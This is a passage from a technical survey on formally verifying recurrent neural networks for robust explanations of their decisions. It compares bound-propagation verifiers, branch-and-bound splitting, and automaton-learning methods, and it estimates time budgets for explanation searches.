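At a change of 0.11, the finest grid certified more than three times as many reviews as single planes, but took about 12 times as long. The grid only supplies candidate planes. The verifier averages them into one plane on each side of the surface for the whole rectangle, so each candidate must bound the surface over that whole rectangle, as PROVER requires. Lin and colleagues don't state whether DeepPrism enforces this for its grids, or how many units or steps the text and speech networks have. The table omits RNN-Guard because its published shares for film reviews are identical to those for spoken digits (51%, 39%, 27%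 and 11%), which suggests a copying error.

### What the comparisons share

Each paper tested its competing tools on the same networks with the same perturbations, but these differed between papers. None of the studies compared Cert-RNN directly with PROVER or DeepPrism. Cert-RNN and PROVER each beat POPQORN, but Cert-RNN did so on pen movements and PROVER on ten sliced images.

Comparing results on film reviews across papers could be misleading. DeepPrism certified 84% of the reviews when every word could move by up to 0.05, while Cert-RNN's average radius was 0.0080 when only one word could move. A better verifier is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because DeepPrism's single planes were only moderately better than PROVER's on the same task. The networks, their training and the length of the texts may matter more.

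Like POPQORN, the three methods do not return counterexamples (PROVER, for example, outputs only "certified" or "not certified"), so they suit a greedy explanation search better than a hitting-set search.

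## Splitting the cases that linear bounds leave open

When linear bounds are too loose to settle a query, a greedy explanation search keeps fixed a word that it might have been able to free. Lin and Hong try to settle such queries by splitting them into cases. Their verifier picks one neuron at one time step, considers its positive and negative values separately, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in each case. The prediction is safe overall if it is safe in both cases.

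### Two branches for one neuron

The method starts with POPQORN's linear bounds. If these fail, Lin and Hong look for neurons whose input interval $[l, u]$ contains both negative and positive values, and split that interval at zero into two branches. ReLU returns 0 on $[l, 0]$ and its input unchanged on $[0, u]$, so neither branch needs a relaxation for that neuron.

Their example is a network that reads two steps, with a perturbation radius of 0.05. Two neurons have intervals that cross zero, one at step 1 (−0.04 to 0.09) and one at step 2 (−0.02 to 0.05). The verifier splits only the first:

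| Case | Lowest score of the original label | Highest score of any other label | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.18 | 0.21 | no |
| Positive branch | 0.23 | 0.19 | yes |
| Negative branch | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes |

The two branches together cover every allowed input, so the prediction is proved without splitting the second neuron. The scores are made up for illustration.

If a branch fails, the verifier splits another neuron in that branch. It returns "unknown" when it has no suitable neurons left or reaches a limit on successive splits.

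A split does not always improve the bounds, even for ReLU. The earlier one-unit network $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs between −0.2 and 0.4, is an example. Parallel lines gave a lower bound of −0.333 on $y_2$, the input to the ReLU at step 2, although the true minimum is −0.2. In the positive branch of a split at step 1, $h_1 = x_1$, so $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The minimum of this sum over all the original inputs is −0.4, which is looser than the earlier −0.333. It occurs at $x_1 = -0.2$, which belongs to the other branch.

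As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, linear bound propagation treats each neuron independently and can't pass on the condition that defines a branch. The verifier β-CROWN adds this condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. In the example, $x_1 \ge 0$ throughout the positive branch, so

$$y_2 \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \beta x_1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the first input cancels out and the bound becomes −0.2, which is exact. In a larger network, the verifier adjusts the multipliers of all the split neurons together with the slopes of the lines.

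Lin and Hong's formulas for the final scores have no such term. A split changes a neuron's interval and the lines that depend on it, but the final bound still takes the worst case over the whole perturbation set. The bound remains sound, because considering too many inputs can only loosen it, but the splits may tighten it less than they could.

### Which neuron to split

Lin and Hong prefer early splits because early relaxation errors do the most harm. Splitting a neuron at step 1 can narrow the intervals of every hidden unit at later steps, while a split at the last step affects only the final score. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* had already used a related idea for feed-forward ReLU networks, choosing splits by their indirect effect on the relaxations of later nodes.

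The preference for early splits is only a rule of thumb. These are the lower bounds on $y_3$ in the one-unit network, using parallel lines and including the conditions that define the branches:

| Neuron split | Lower bound on $y_3$ |
|---|---|
| None | −0.435 |
| Step 1 | −0.36 |
| Step 2 | −0.2 |

The later split is better here because it makes the only ReLU at step 2 exact, which removes all the error accumulated up to that point. In a layer of 64 units, the same split would make one unit exact and leave the other 63 unchanged.

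To choose among the neurons, Lin and Hong use a gradient-based version of SHAP. It compares the network's behaviour on the original input with its behaviour on random inputs from the perturbation set, and estimates how much each hidden unit at each step contributes to the original label's score. The verifier discards neurons whose intervals don't cross zero and keeps the five with the largest SHAP scores in absolute value. It splits these in time order, even if a later one has a higher SHAP score. Splitting all five in every branch takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits, which matches the experiments' limit of 31 refinements.

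SHAP scores don't guarantee that the highest-scoring features are enough to determine a prediction, and in Bassan and colleagues' tests they rarely were. But using SHAP to choose which neuron to split can't produce a false proof, because the two branches cover all the allowed inputs whichever neuron is chosen. A poor choice only wastes time or leaves the query unanswered.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) does the reverse, using bound propagation and splitting to prove limits on SHAP values. For one sample from the Steel dataset, the best of the bounding methods it compares located the values to within 1.52% of the network output being explained, compared with 17.7% for interval arithmetic.

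Another limitation is that SHAP scores measure how much a neuron contributes to the label's score, rather than how much relaxation error its bounds introduce. For a ReLU with an interval from −0.001 to 0.9, the parallel bounding lines are only about 0.001 apart, so splitting it gains almost nothing even if its SHAP score is high. For an interval from −0.4 to 0.5, the lines are 0.22 apart. Lin and Hong did not compare SHAP's choices with random ones, so their results don't show how much the scores help.

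### Where to split a smooth function

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU, but sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so both branches still need a relaxation. For these functions, Lin and Hong choose the split point $p$ that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines:

$$P(p) = \int_l^p \big(\overline{h}_1(v) - \underline{h}_1(v)\big)\,dv + \int_p^u \big(\overline{h}_2(v) - \underline{h}_2(v)\big)\,dv.$$

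$\overline{h}_1$ and $\underline{h}_1$ are the upper and lower lines on the left part of the interval, and $\overline{h}_2$ and $\underline{h}_2$ are those on the right part.

The best point can be far from zero. Suppose the input to a tanh ranges from −0.5 to 3. Choosing the lines that enclose the smallest area in each part gives the following totals:

| Split point | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
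| No split | 2.04 |
| 0 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

A split near 1 is about the best choice because it separates the steep part of the curve from the flat part, whereas a split at 0 leaves the whole bend in the right-hand branch.

Lin and Hong argue that this rule never loosens the abstraction, because choosing $p = l$ or $p = u$ is the same as not splitting. This argument proves only that the total area can't grow. As the example with the flat and parallel ReLU lines showed, a smaller area can still give a worse bound on the score. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old bound whenever the new one is looser, since the old bound remains valid in both branches.

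### How many proofs the splits recover

Lin and Hong used the first 50 samples from each dataset, including any that the network misclassified. They let every time step change and measured each time step's change by its Euclidean length. For each sample, they raised the radius from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, up to a maximum of 0.1. They then tried refinement at the radius where the bounds failed and counted the sample as "recovered" if it succeeded. The radius sweep follows *Towards an effective and interpretable refinement approach for DNN verification* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

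Recovery by this definition is a small improvement. Unless the plain bounds failed at the first radius tested, they had succeeded at a radius 0.001 smaller, so refinement may have increased a recovered sample's verified radius by less than 0.001. The counts don't show how much larger a radius refinement could have verified.

One test cut CIFAR10 images, small colour photographs, into 8 to 32 pieces and fed them to plain recurrent networks. These are the numbers of recovered samples:

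| Steps | ReLU, 16 units | Tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 16 | 34 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

With 64 units, the plain bounds eventually failed on all 50 samples at every length. Refinement recovered 32 of them for the ReLU network at 8 steps but only 12 at 32 steps. For the tanh network, the number fell from 30 to 4. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence. These networks have 512 hidden neurons over 8 steps and 2,048 over 32, but the verifier considers splitting only five of them in either case.

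Digits recorded as pen movements have 30 to 45 steps, which is closer to the length of a film review. At 45 steps, refinement with 64 units recovered 3 of 50 samples for ReLU and 6 for tanh. With 128 tanh units, it recovered none at 35 or 40 steps. Some of the remaining samples may not have been robust at that radius, in which case no verifier could have proved them robust. Lin and Hong report no attacks that would identify such cases.

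Refinement took longer than the plain bounds in every setting, especially for tanh, which needs new bounding lines in each branch. The SHAP scores account for less of the running time because the verifier computes them only once per sample.

For LSTMs, Lin and Hong split the inputs to the sigmoid and tanh gates at the point of smallest area. (They appear to have split the plain tanh networks at zero.) The LSTMs read images of digits in one to seven steps. The table gives the number of recovered samples out of those on which the plain bounds failed:

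| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong emphasise that the number of recovered samples first rises and then falls as length increases. Much of the rise occurs because more samples fail the plain bounds, which leaves more to recover. With 32 units, the share of failures that refinement recovered fell at every increase in length, from 88% at one step to 16% at seven. Each extra step adds several gate relaxations per unit, while the number of splits stays the same.

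### Branch and bound for any nonlinear function

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which also splits smooth functions at the points that leave the smallest area between the bounding lines. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. It keeps a pool of unsolved branches and bounds many of them in parallel on a graphics processor. It stops when it has proved every branch or time runs out.

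GenBaB can split any number that enters a nonlinear function, including either factor of a product. In an LSTM, the cell state enters both the tanh at the current step and the multiplication by the forget gate at the next step. One split of the cell state therefore tightens two relaxations, and GenBaB chooses the split point that minimizes the sum of their gaps.

For a product $xy$ with $a \le x \le b$ and $c \le y \le d$, α,β-CROWN starts from two lower planes:

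$$xy \ge cx + ay - ac, \qquad xy \ge dx + by - bd.$$

For $x$ in $[a,b]$ and $y$ in $[c,d]$, two planes bound the product $xy$ from below: $cx+ay-ac$ and $dx+by-bd$. The first is a valid bound because $(x-a)(y-c)$ can't be negative, and the second because $(b-x)(d-y)$ can't be negative. The verifier takes a weighted average of the two and tunes the weights to improve the final score, much as PROVER does with its candidate planes. The first plane's largest error is $(b-a)(d-c)$, so splitting the range of $x$ in half halves this error.

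Searching for the best split point during verification would be slow, so GenBaB computes a table of split points in advance for intervals between −5 and 5. This takes 761 seconds for an LSTM but is done only once per network, so an explanation search can use the same table for every query about every text.

GenBaB also selects neurons more directly than Lin and Hong do. For each candidate, it updates the relaxations that the split would change and estimates the resulting bound on the final score. To avoid a full backward pass for every candidate, it uses linear bounds saved from the first pass, which connect each neuron directly to the input. In Shi and colleagues' tests on four-layer feed-forward networks with sine activations and 100 units per layer, replacing a simpler rule that ignored part of the linear bound with this one raised the number of proofs from 9 to 56 out of 100.

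After a split, GenBaB updates the intervals of the split neurons but doesn't recompute those of later neurons. It uses multipliers to account for the conditions that define each branch, as β-CROWN does. Each branch therefore takes less computation than in Lin and Hong's method, which recomputes every later step, but an early split can't narrow the intervals of later neurons.

Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs with a limit of 300 seconds per image. One was the seven-step digit network with 32 units from PROVER's own tests. The other two read CIFAR10 images in four steps. For these, Shi and colleagues kept only images that basic linear bounds couldn't prove and for which an attack had found no counterexample. Each test used up to 100 images:

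| Network | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the digits, α,β-CROWN proved 19 more images than PROVER before any splitting, and splitting added only two more. It had this lead even though it relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, while PROVER uses planes designed for an LSTM's gate products. The bounds around a single gate are evidently a poor guide to how many predictions a verifier can prove.

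Splitting added four proofs on one CIFAR10 LSTM and five on the other. It helped far more on vision transformers, which also contain products, and raised the number of proofs on one of them from 1 to 49. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The fixed intervals of later neurons may be part of the reason, since errors in an LSTM build up from step to step. The bounds may also be too loose before the first split, which is how Shi and colleagues explain GenBaB's small gains on some sigmoid and tanh networks.

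No one has directly compared GenBaB with Lin and Hong's method. Both sets of tests include a 32-unit LSTM that reads digits in seven steps, but Lin and Hong measure perturbations by Euclidean length and count recoveries at a different radius for each sample, whereas Shi and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 0.01. Lin and Hong also start from weaker bounds, so some of the samples they recovered might not have needed a split if the verifier had first tuned its lines and planes as α,β-CROWN does. Neither study tested splitting on an LSTM with more than seven steps.

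## Verifying a finite automaton learned from the network

The verifiers described so far calculate with the network's weights, and they get slower or less precise as the text gets longer. Another approach runs the network on many inputs without examining its weights, builds a finite automaton that gives the same answers, and checks the property on the automaton.

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string of letters and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts the string if the last state it reaches is an accepting state. For a text classifier, each letter stands for one word of the vocabulary and a string is a text. Because the number of states is finite, a program called a model checker can prove facts about strings of every length at once.

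Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine learning and checking in one procedure. Their later article, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), states the assumptions that the inputs come from a finite set of symbols and that the network either accepts or rejects. A classifier with several labels can be treated as one label against the rest. The procedure doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it doesn't need bounding planes for the gates of an LSTM.

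### Learning and checking in turns

Let $L(R)$ be the set of strings that the network $R$ accepts, and $L(A)$ the set that it is allowed to accept. The specification $A$ is itself a finite automaton, and the property is $L(R) \subseteq L(A)$. The procedure works as follows:

1. L*, a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin, runs the network on short strings until the answers determine a candidate automaton $H$.
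2. The model checker tests whether $L(H) \subseteq L(A)$.
3. If it finds a string that $H$ accepts and $A$ forbids, the procedure runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the string is a real error and the search ends. If not, the candidate was wrong, and L* uses the string to build a better one.
4. If the model checker finds nothing, the procedure samples random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the answer is "property satisfied".

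A positive answer therefore depends on both inclusions in $L(R) \subseteq L(H) \subseteq L(A)$. The model checker proves the second, but only random testing supports the first.

One example is the one-unit network $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, where the letter a has the embedding 1, b has the embedding −1, and the network accepts a string when the final hidden state is 0. L* first tries the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. The network rejects a and aa but accepts the others, so the first candidate has two states and accepts every string that doesn't end in a. The table shows the procedure for two properties.

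| Property | Candidate | String that violates it | Network's final state | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accepted string ends in aab | 2 states | aab | 1 (rejects) | refine |
| No accepted string ends in aab | 3 states | none | – | sampling, then "satisfied" |
| No accepted string contains aaa | 2 states | aaab | 2 (rejects) | refine |
| No accepted string contains aaa | 4 states | aaabbb | 0 (accepts) | real error |

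The three-state automaton counts the same way as the network, except that its count never goes above 2. It therefore accepts aaabb, which the network rejects with a final count of 1. This error is harmless here, because the automaton only has to accept everything that the network accepts. Its count never exceeds the network's, so it is 0 whenever the network's is, and sampling can't find a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects.

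Loops in the automaton suggest other strings that the network may misclassify. The four-state automaton stays at 0 when it reads more b's, and the network does accept aaabbbb, aaabbbbb and so on. The automaton also stays at 3 when it reads more a's, which suggests that the network wrongly accepts aaaabbb too, but on that string the network ends at 1 and rejects. One therefore has to run the network on each candidate. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call the families of strings that pass this check "faulty flows" and see them as hints at the underlying fault.

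L* is certain to finish only if some finite automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. No such automaton exists for the example network, because it can count without limit. L* happened to finish on both properties, but Khmelnitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may run forever. An exact method wouldn't always succeed either, given Bollig's undecidability result for strings of unlimited length.

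They compared the procedure with two simpler methods. One checks random strings against the specification without learning an automaton. The other extracts an automaton first and then model-checks it, so a property proved for the automaton may not hold for the network, and a counterexample may be spurious. In their experiments, the combined procedure had advantages over both, and random testing did not work well. According to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier version of the work, the combined procedure finds small counterexamples quickly and can extend them to faulty flows, whereas random testing produces only isolated strings.

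*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* presents a related method that learns the set of violations directly instead of the whole network. If the learned set is empty, the method gives a proven upper bound on the probability that the network violates the property. If the set is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, and the method returns real examples.

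### What "property satisfied" means

The random strings in step 4 come from a chosen distribution. By default, all letters are equally likely, and the string ends with a fixed probability $p$ before each new letter, which gives an average length of $1/p - 1$. A positive answer means that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$,

$$\Pr\big(w \in L(R) \setminus L(A)\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is a random string from the same distribution. In other words, errors may exist, but they are probably rare. The test uses $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ strings, which is 26,492 when $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.01.

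Each test uses 26,492 random strings, far more than a single test needs. If errors made up at least 1% of the distribution, 459 random strings would include an error with a probability of 99%. The extra strings are useful because the procedure may test many candidates, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The theorem of Khmelnitsky and colleagues gives the same confidence however many candidates the procedure tests. With 26,492 strings per test, the chance of a lucky pass is so small that repetition makes no practical difference.

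The choice of distribution is a more serious problem for explanations. Suppose a candidate explanation fixes five words of a 20-word text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A finite automaton can represent the allowed texts, and one can check whether the network gives them all the original label. But under the default distribution, a random text matches the five fixed words with probability at most $10^{-20}$, so the network could misclassify every allowed text and still satisfy the bound with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The same problem affects robustness around a single text, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues define by the number of differing words or by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

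Sampling only from the allowed texts would avoid this. The result would then resemble an anchor's precision, with a stated error and confidence.

In other respects, the method covers more than the earlier verifiers. It can handle insertions and deletions, and its counterexamples are always sequences of real words, unlike those from a nearest-neighbour box. Because it checks only sequences of real words, a positive answer does not cover points between the embeddings.

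### Registers for numerical inputs

A finite alphabet suits words better than measurements. For example, an automaton that sorts prices into ten bands can't detect a price rise within a band. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses automata with a few registers, which store earlier values to compare with later ones. One register is enough to recognise strictly increasing sequences, because it can hold the previous value.

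Simulated annealing learns the automaton by making random changes to it. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the automaton's agreement with the network. An exact checker then looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the automaton's label. The checker needs to consider only values that occur in the input or the automaton, a fixed upper and lower limit, and values arbitrarily close to these. The search is therefore a shortest-path problem, which takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers, but the time grows exponentially with that number.

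For the increasing sequence 1, 4, 6, the last value has to fall to 4 before the label changes, which is a distance of 2. This result depends on how distance is measured. Under dynamic time warping, a common distance for time series, repeating a value adds no distance. The sequence 1, 4, 4, 6 is therefore at distance 0 from the original, but it is not strictly increasing, so no increasing sequence is robust under this measure.

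When the checker finds a change, the tool runs the network on the new sequence. If the network's label changes too, the network is not robust there. Otherwise, the sequence becomes a new training example for the automaton.

Hong and colleagues tested 18 artificial languages and one image task, in which the network reads the average brightness of each row of a handwritten digit and decides whether the digit is a 1. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on each task and used five distances, which makes 190 runs:

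| Distance | Automaton accepted as robust | Network shown not to be robust | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the last value | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Sum of all changes | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| Number of changed values | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Insertions, deletions, substitutions | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 38 | 0 |

The 180 runs that gave an answer took a median of about three minutes, almost all of it spent learning the automaton. The tool discarded 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's label but not the network's. Under dynamic time warping, 36 of the 38 counterexamples differed in length from the original input, so a verifier for fixed-length sequences could not have found them.

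The tool accepts an automaton only if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 random inputs. With 95% confidence, the two then agree on at least 90% of the input distribution. But a run may test up to ten automata, each with a 5% risk of error, so the combined risk can be as high as 50%. Hong and colleagues give a correction for this, which here would take about 460 more samples per test.

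They also point out that the robustness guarantee covers only the automaton, so the network may still change its label at a nearby point where the automaton does not. Their automata read one number per step, so they don't apply directly to word embeddings with five or 100 coordinates.

### Explaining an automaton's decision

Once an automaton has been learned, a minimal explanation of its decision is easy to compute. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the greedy algorithm to strings, where a free letter may change to any other letter.

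Each check tracks the set of states the automaton could be in after each letter. These sets play the same role as the sets $H_i$ of possible hidden states, but they are finite and exact, so no relaxation is necessary. For a string of $n$ letters and an automaton with $m$ states and alphabet $\Sigma$, computing a minimal explanation takes $O(|\Sigma|\,m\,n^2)$ time.

Take the string aabbb and the three-state automaton that counts up to 2 and accepts at 0:

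| Free letters | Possible final states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | stays free |
| 1st, 2nd | 0 | stays free |
| 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 0 | stays free |
| 1st to 4th | 0, 1 | 4th stays fixed |
| 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th | 0, 1, 2 | 5th stays fixed |

The explanation is the last two b's. Whatever the first three letters are, the automaton's count is at most 2, and two b's bring it back to 0.

This explanation is false for the network. If the first three letters are all a, the network's hidden state reaches 3, and two b's lower it only to 1. The network needs all three b's to guarantee acceptance. Yet this automaton passed the sampling test in the earlier example. That test only checked for strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, while an explanation of acceptance fails on strings that the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

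Cuartas Granada and colleagues also allow a free letter to become a longer string, which can make an explanation grow. One of their automata rejects ceccd, and it rejects every other five-letter string with e in second place, so the e alone is enough to explain the rejection when the length is fixed. If each free letter may become several letters, the e is no longer enough, because the automaton accepts abeeee, and the explanation must also include the c after the e. For texts, such a guarantee would cover an inserted "not".

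In their experiments they enumerated all the minimal explanations of each decision, which is much harder than finding one, because there can be exponentially many. None of the automata came from a neural network. Most had between 10 and 2,500 states, and the largest, built from signatures of malicious network traffic, had 30,590. The inputs included DNA sequences of up to 2,000 letters. Completed enumerations took about 20 seconds on average, but around 1,000 of the maze problems reached the ten-minute limit.

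The direction of the sampling test determines which explanations could carry over from the automaton to the network. If the automaton accepts everything that the network accepts, then the network rejects everything that the automaton rejects, so explanations of the automaton's rejections also hold for the network. For example, the three-state automaton rejects bbaab, and the two a's are a minimal explanation. They also guarantee that the network rejects the string, since they raise its state to at least 2 and the last letter can lower it only to 1. The inclusion is a mathematical fact in this example, but for a trained network the evidence for it comes from testing random strings, which may have included none of the strings that the explanation covers.

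## Using a recurrent verifier to compute a robust explanation

A verifier for an explanation search should accept a separate perturbation set for each word, return counterexamples for the hitting-set search, and answer many related queries with little computation. For an LSTM, it should also handle the products between gates. No recurrent verifier has met all these requirements at once in its published tests.

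### Comparing the verifiers

All the tools below are sound in theory. The last column lists other teams that ran each tool for a comparison, which is some evidence that its code works outside the group that wrote it.

| Tool | Cells | Guarantee | Counterexamples | Separate set per word | Largest setting tested | Also run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNSVerify | plain, ReLU | complete | yes | possible, untested | two layers of 32 units, 5 steps | Jacoby; Hosseini |
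| RnnVerify | plain, ReLU | incomplete | no | with extra neurons, untested | 8 memory units, 20 steps | Tran |
| Star sets, exact | plain, ReLU | complete | yes | yes | one small network, 20 steps | – |
| Star sets, approximate | plain, ReLU | incomplete | no | yes | 8 memory units, 20 steps | – |
| POPQORN | plain, LSTM, GRU | incomplete | no | yes, one free word at a time | up to 128 units, up to 14 steps | Ryou; Du |
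| Cert-RNN | plain, LSTM | incomplete | no | yes, one free word at a time | 32-unit LSTM, reviews averaging 22 words | – |
| PROVER | LSTM | incomplete | no | yes, one free slice at a time | four layers of 256 units | Lin; Shi |
| DeepPrism | LSTM | incomplete | no | tested only with every step free | 128 units, 4 steps | – |
| Lin and Hong | plain, LSTM | incomplete | no | tested only with every step free | 128 units, 40 steps | – |
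| GenBaB | LSTM and others | incomplete within its time limit | from a separate attack | tested only with every step free | 64 units, 4 steps | – |

Jacoby and colleagues also published RnnVerify's code and benchmarks online. The table omits BPMC2, whose largest test had six steps and random weights, and the automata methods, whose positive answers are statistical.

Exact star sets suit a small ReLU network best, because they accept a set for each word and return counterexamples. For an LSTM, the realistic choice is a greedy search that uses linear bounds from a tool such as PROVER, plus an attack to find counterexamples, which the bounds don't provide.

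Competitions offer little guidance on recurrent networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a contest between four tools on 12 control problems, but all the controllers are feed-forward networks, such as a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. VNN-COMP tests networks in isolation, which is closer to an explanation query. Its past winner α,β-CROWN can verify LSTMs with GenBaB, but the published LSTM tests stop at seven steps, and most texts are far longer.

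When a search goes forwards through a text, the hidden states before the word under test have the same bounds as in earlier queries. A verifier that propagates sets forwards, as the star-set method does, could save those bounds and recompute only the later steps. For 50 words, this reduces the total from 2,500 steps to 1,275, plus one step for each word that stays fixed. Searching backwards from the end also takes 1,275 steps, so it is only slightly faster than a forward search with saved bounds.

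In the work on recurrent verifiers, the closest thing to a robust explanation is the certified radius of a single word. So far, the published results from systems that search for short explanations are for feed-forward networks.

### What an "unknown" does to the search

When a sound verifier returns "unknown", the greedy search keeps the word, so the explanation stays robust but may not be minimal. A good search order can still make the explanation smaller. When Wu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier, their explanations for digits averaged 467 pixels in random order and 331 when the search freed the least influential pixels first.

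An "unknown" can make the explanation shorter, because keeping one word fixed leaves more room to free others. In the "warm witty brilliant" example, suppose the verifier's lower bound is 0.2 too low whenever "brilliant" is free and exact otherwise. The backward search tests "brilliant" first. The true minimum is 3, but the verifier proves only 2.8, so "brilliant" stays fixed. The search then frees "witty" and "warm", which lower the final state to exactly 3, and returns "brilliant" alone. With a complete verifier, the same order gave "warm" and "witty". A minimal explanation is minimal only for its own order, so a weaker verifier can produce a shorter one by luck.

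A second pass is pointless with a complete verifier but can be worthwhile with an incomplete one. An "unknown" result provides no counterexample, so a slower, more precise verifier may still free the word. The second pass would need to recheck only the undecided words.

Attacks can reduce the number of undecided words. For each kept word, an attack frees that word along with all the words already free and searches for an input that changes the label. Finding one proves that the word has to stay. If the attack succeeds for every kept word, the explanation is minimal even though the verifier is incomplete. Otherwise, the number of words for which it fails is an upper limit on how many more could be removed from this explanation.

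*FAME* uses this check for images and can run the attacks in parallel. On images of digits, the attacks appear to have left an average of 44 pixels undecided for a fully connected network and 104 for a convolutional one. A final search with a complete verifier shortened the average explanation by less than one pixel for the fully connected network and by about nine for the convolutional one. Many of the undecided pixels were therefore probably necessary, but the attacks had failed to show it.

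The hitting-set search is more fragile, because when the verifier returns "unknown", the search has no new set to add to its collection Γ. If attacks find no counterexample either, one way to continue is to add the set of all words that were free in the failed query, so that the next candidate must fix at least one of them. The search eventually finishes, because the whole text is always a robust explanation and checking it is trivial.

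This workaround preserves the guarantee, but the explanation may no longer have minimum cost. Suppose genuine counterexamples have led the search to "brilliant", but the verifier can't prove that this word is sufficient. The search adds the set {"warm", "witty"} to Γ, and its next candidate has two words, for example "warm" and "brilliant". If the verifier proves that these are sufficient, the search returns an explanation of cost 2. The genuine counterexamples alone still allow an explanation of cost 1, so the true minimum is either 1 or 2. Reporting both numbers would show how much the incomplete verifier may have added to the cost.

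### Do loose bounds favour early words?

Loose bounds may also affect which words stay in the explanation. As with the radii of single words, the verifier has to relax more steps when an early word is free. A query about an early word is therefore more likely to return "unknown", in which case the search would keep that word. This is an inference from how the verifiers work, not an experimental result.

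The search order can strengthen this effect. A search that starts at the end of the text tests the early words last, when many other words are already free and the margin is smallest. The explanation might then consist mostly of early words, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network relies most on them.

The network may actually be more sensitive to late inputs than to early ones. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) searched for pairs of similar input sequences whose final outputs differed most. In their example with 100 steps, the two sequences were identical until near the end. They had trained these networks so that the effects of old inputs fade, so a text classifier may have a longer memory. But if a network does forget early inputs, an explanation full of early words should be suspect.

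One could test for the bias directly on a small ReLU network by running a greedy search with exact star sets, recording every query, and repeating the same queries in the approximate mode. The queries must be the same because a single different answer would change all the later queries in the search. Any query that only the exact mode proves shows a failure of the verifier rather than a dependence of the network. If these failures are concentrated on early words, the bias is real.

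For LSTMs, which have no exact method, attacks on the kept words would give partial evidence, as they would for single-word radii.

### A time budget for 50 words

A greedy search over a 50-word text takes 50 queries. These take about 4.5 minutes at RnnVerify's median time of 5.39 seconds per query, or about 41 minutes at its mean of 48.67 seconds. The mean gives a better estimate of the total because a few very slow queries can account for most of it.

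These estimates optimistically assume that the times for networks of about 220 neurons carry over to a longer text with separate limits for each word. A third of RnnVerify's queries were inconclusive. At that rate, about 16 of the 50 words would stay in the explanation only because their queries were inconclusive.

The same calculation for other tools gives a wide range:

| Tool and test | Time per query | 50 queries |
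|---|---|---|
| Star sets, full relaxation, 8 memory units, 20 steps | 0.07 s | 4 s |
| Star sets, approximate, same network | 11 s | 9 min |
| DeepPrism, single planes, film reviews | 23 s | 19 min |
| PROVER, tuned planes, 32-unit LSTM, 7 steps | 32 s | 27 min |
| DeepPrism, 16 rectangles, film reviews | 223 s | 3.1 h |
| GenBaB, at its time limit | 300 s | 4.2 h |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The table does show a tradeoff between speed and precision. Full relaxation would finish in seconds, but it proved only about half as many cases as the slower approximate mode. A sensible search would try the fastest bounds first and send only the unanswered queries to a slower tool.

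Explanation queries also differ from these tests in difficulty. The tests let every step vary, while a search starts with one free word and frees more as it goes, so its early queries should be easier to prove than its late ones. For most of the tools, though, a 50-word text would be much longer than any sequence in the published tests whose sequence lengths are known.

### Fewer queries and smaller networks

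Work on feed-forward networks has sped up explanation searches by testing features in a better order, testing several at once, and shrinking the network. The first two methods don't depend on the architecture.

VeriX, the system of Wu and colleagues, frees the least influential features first. Its measure of influence is

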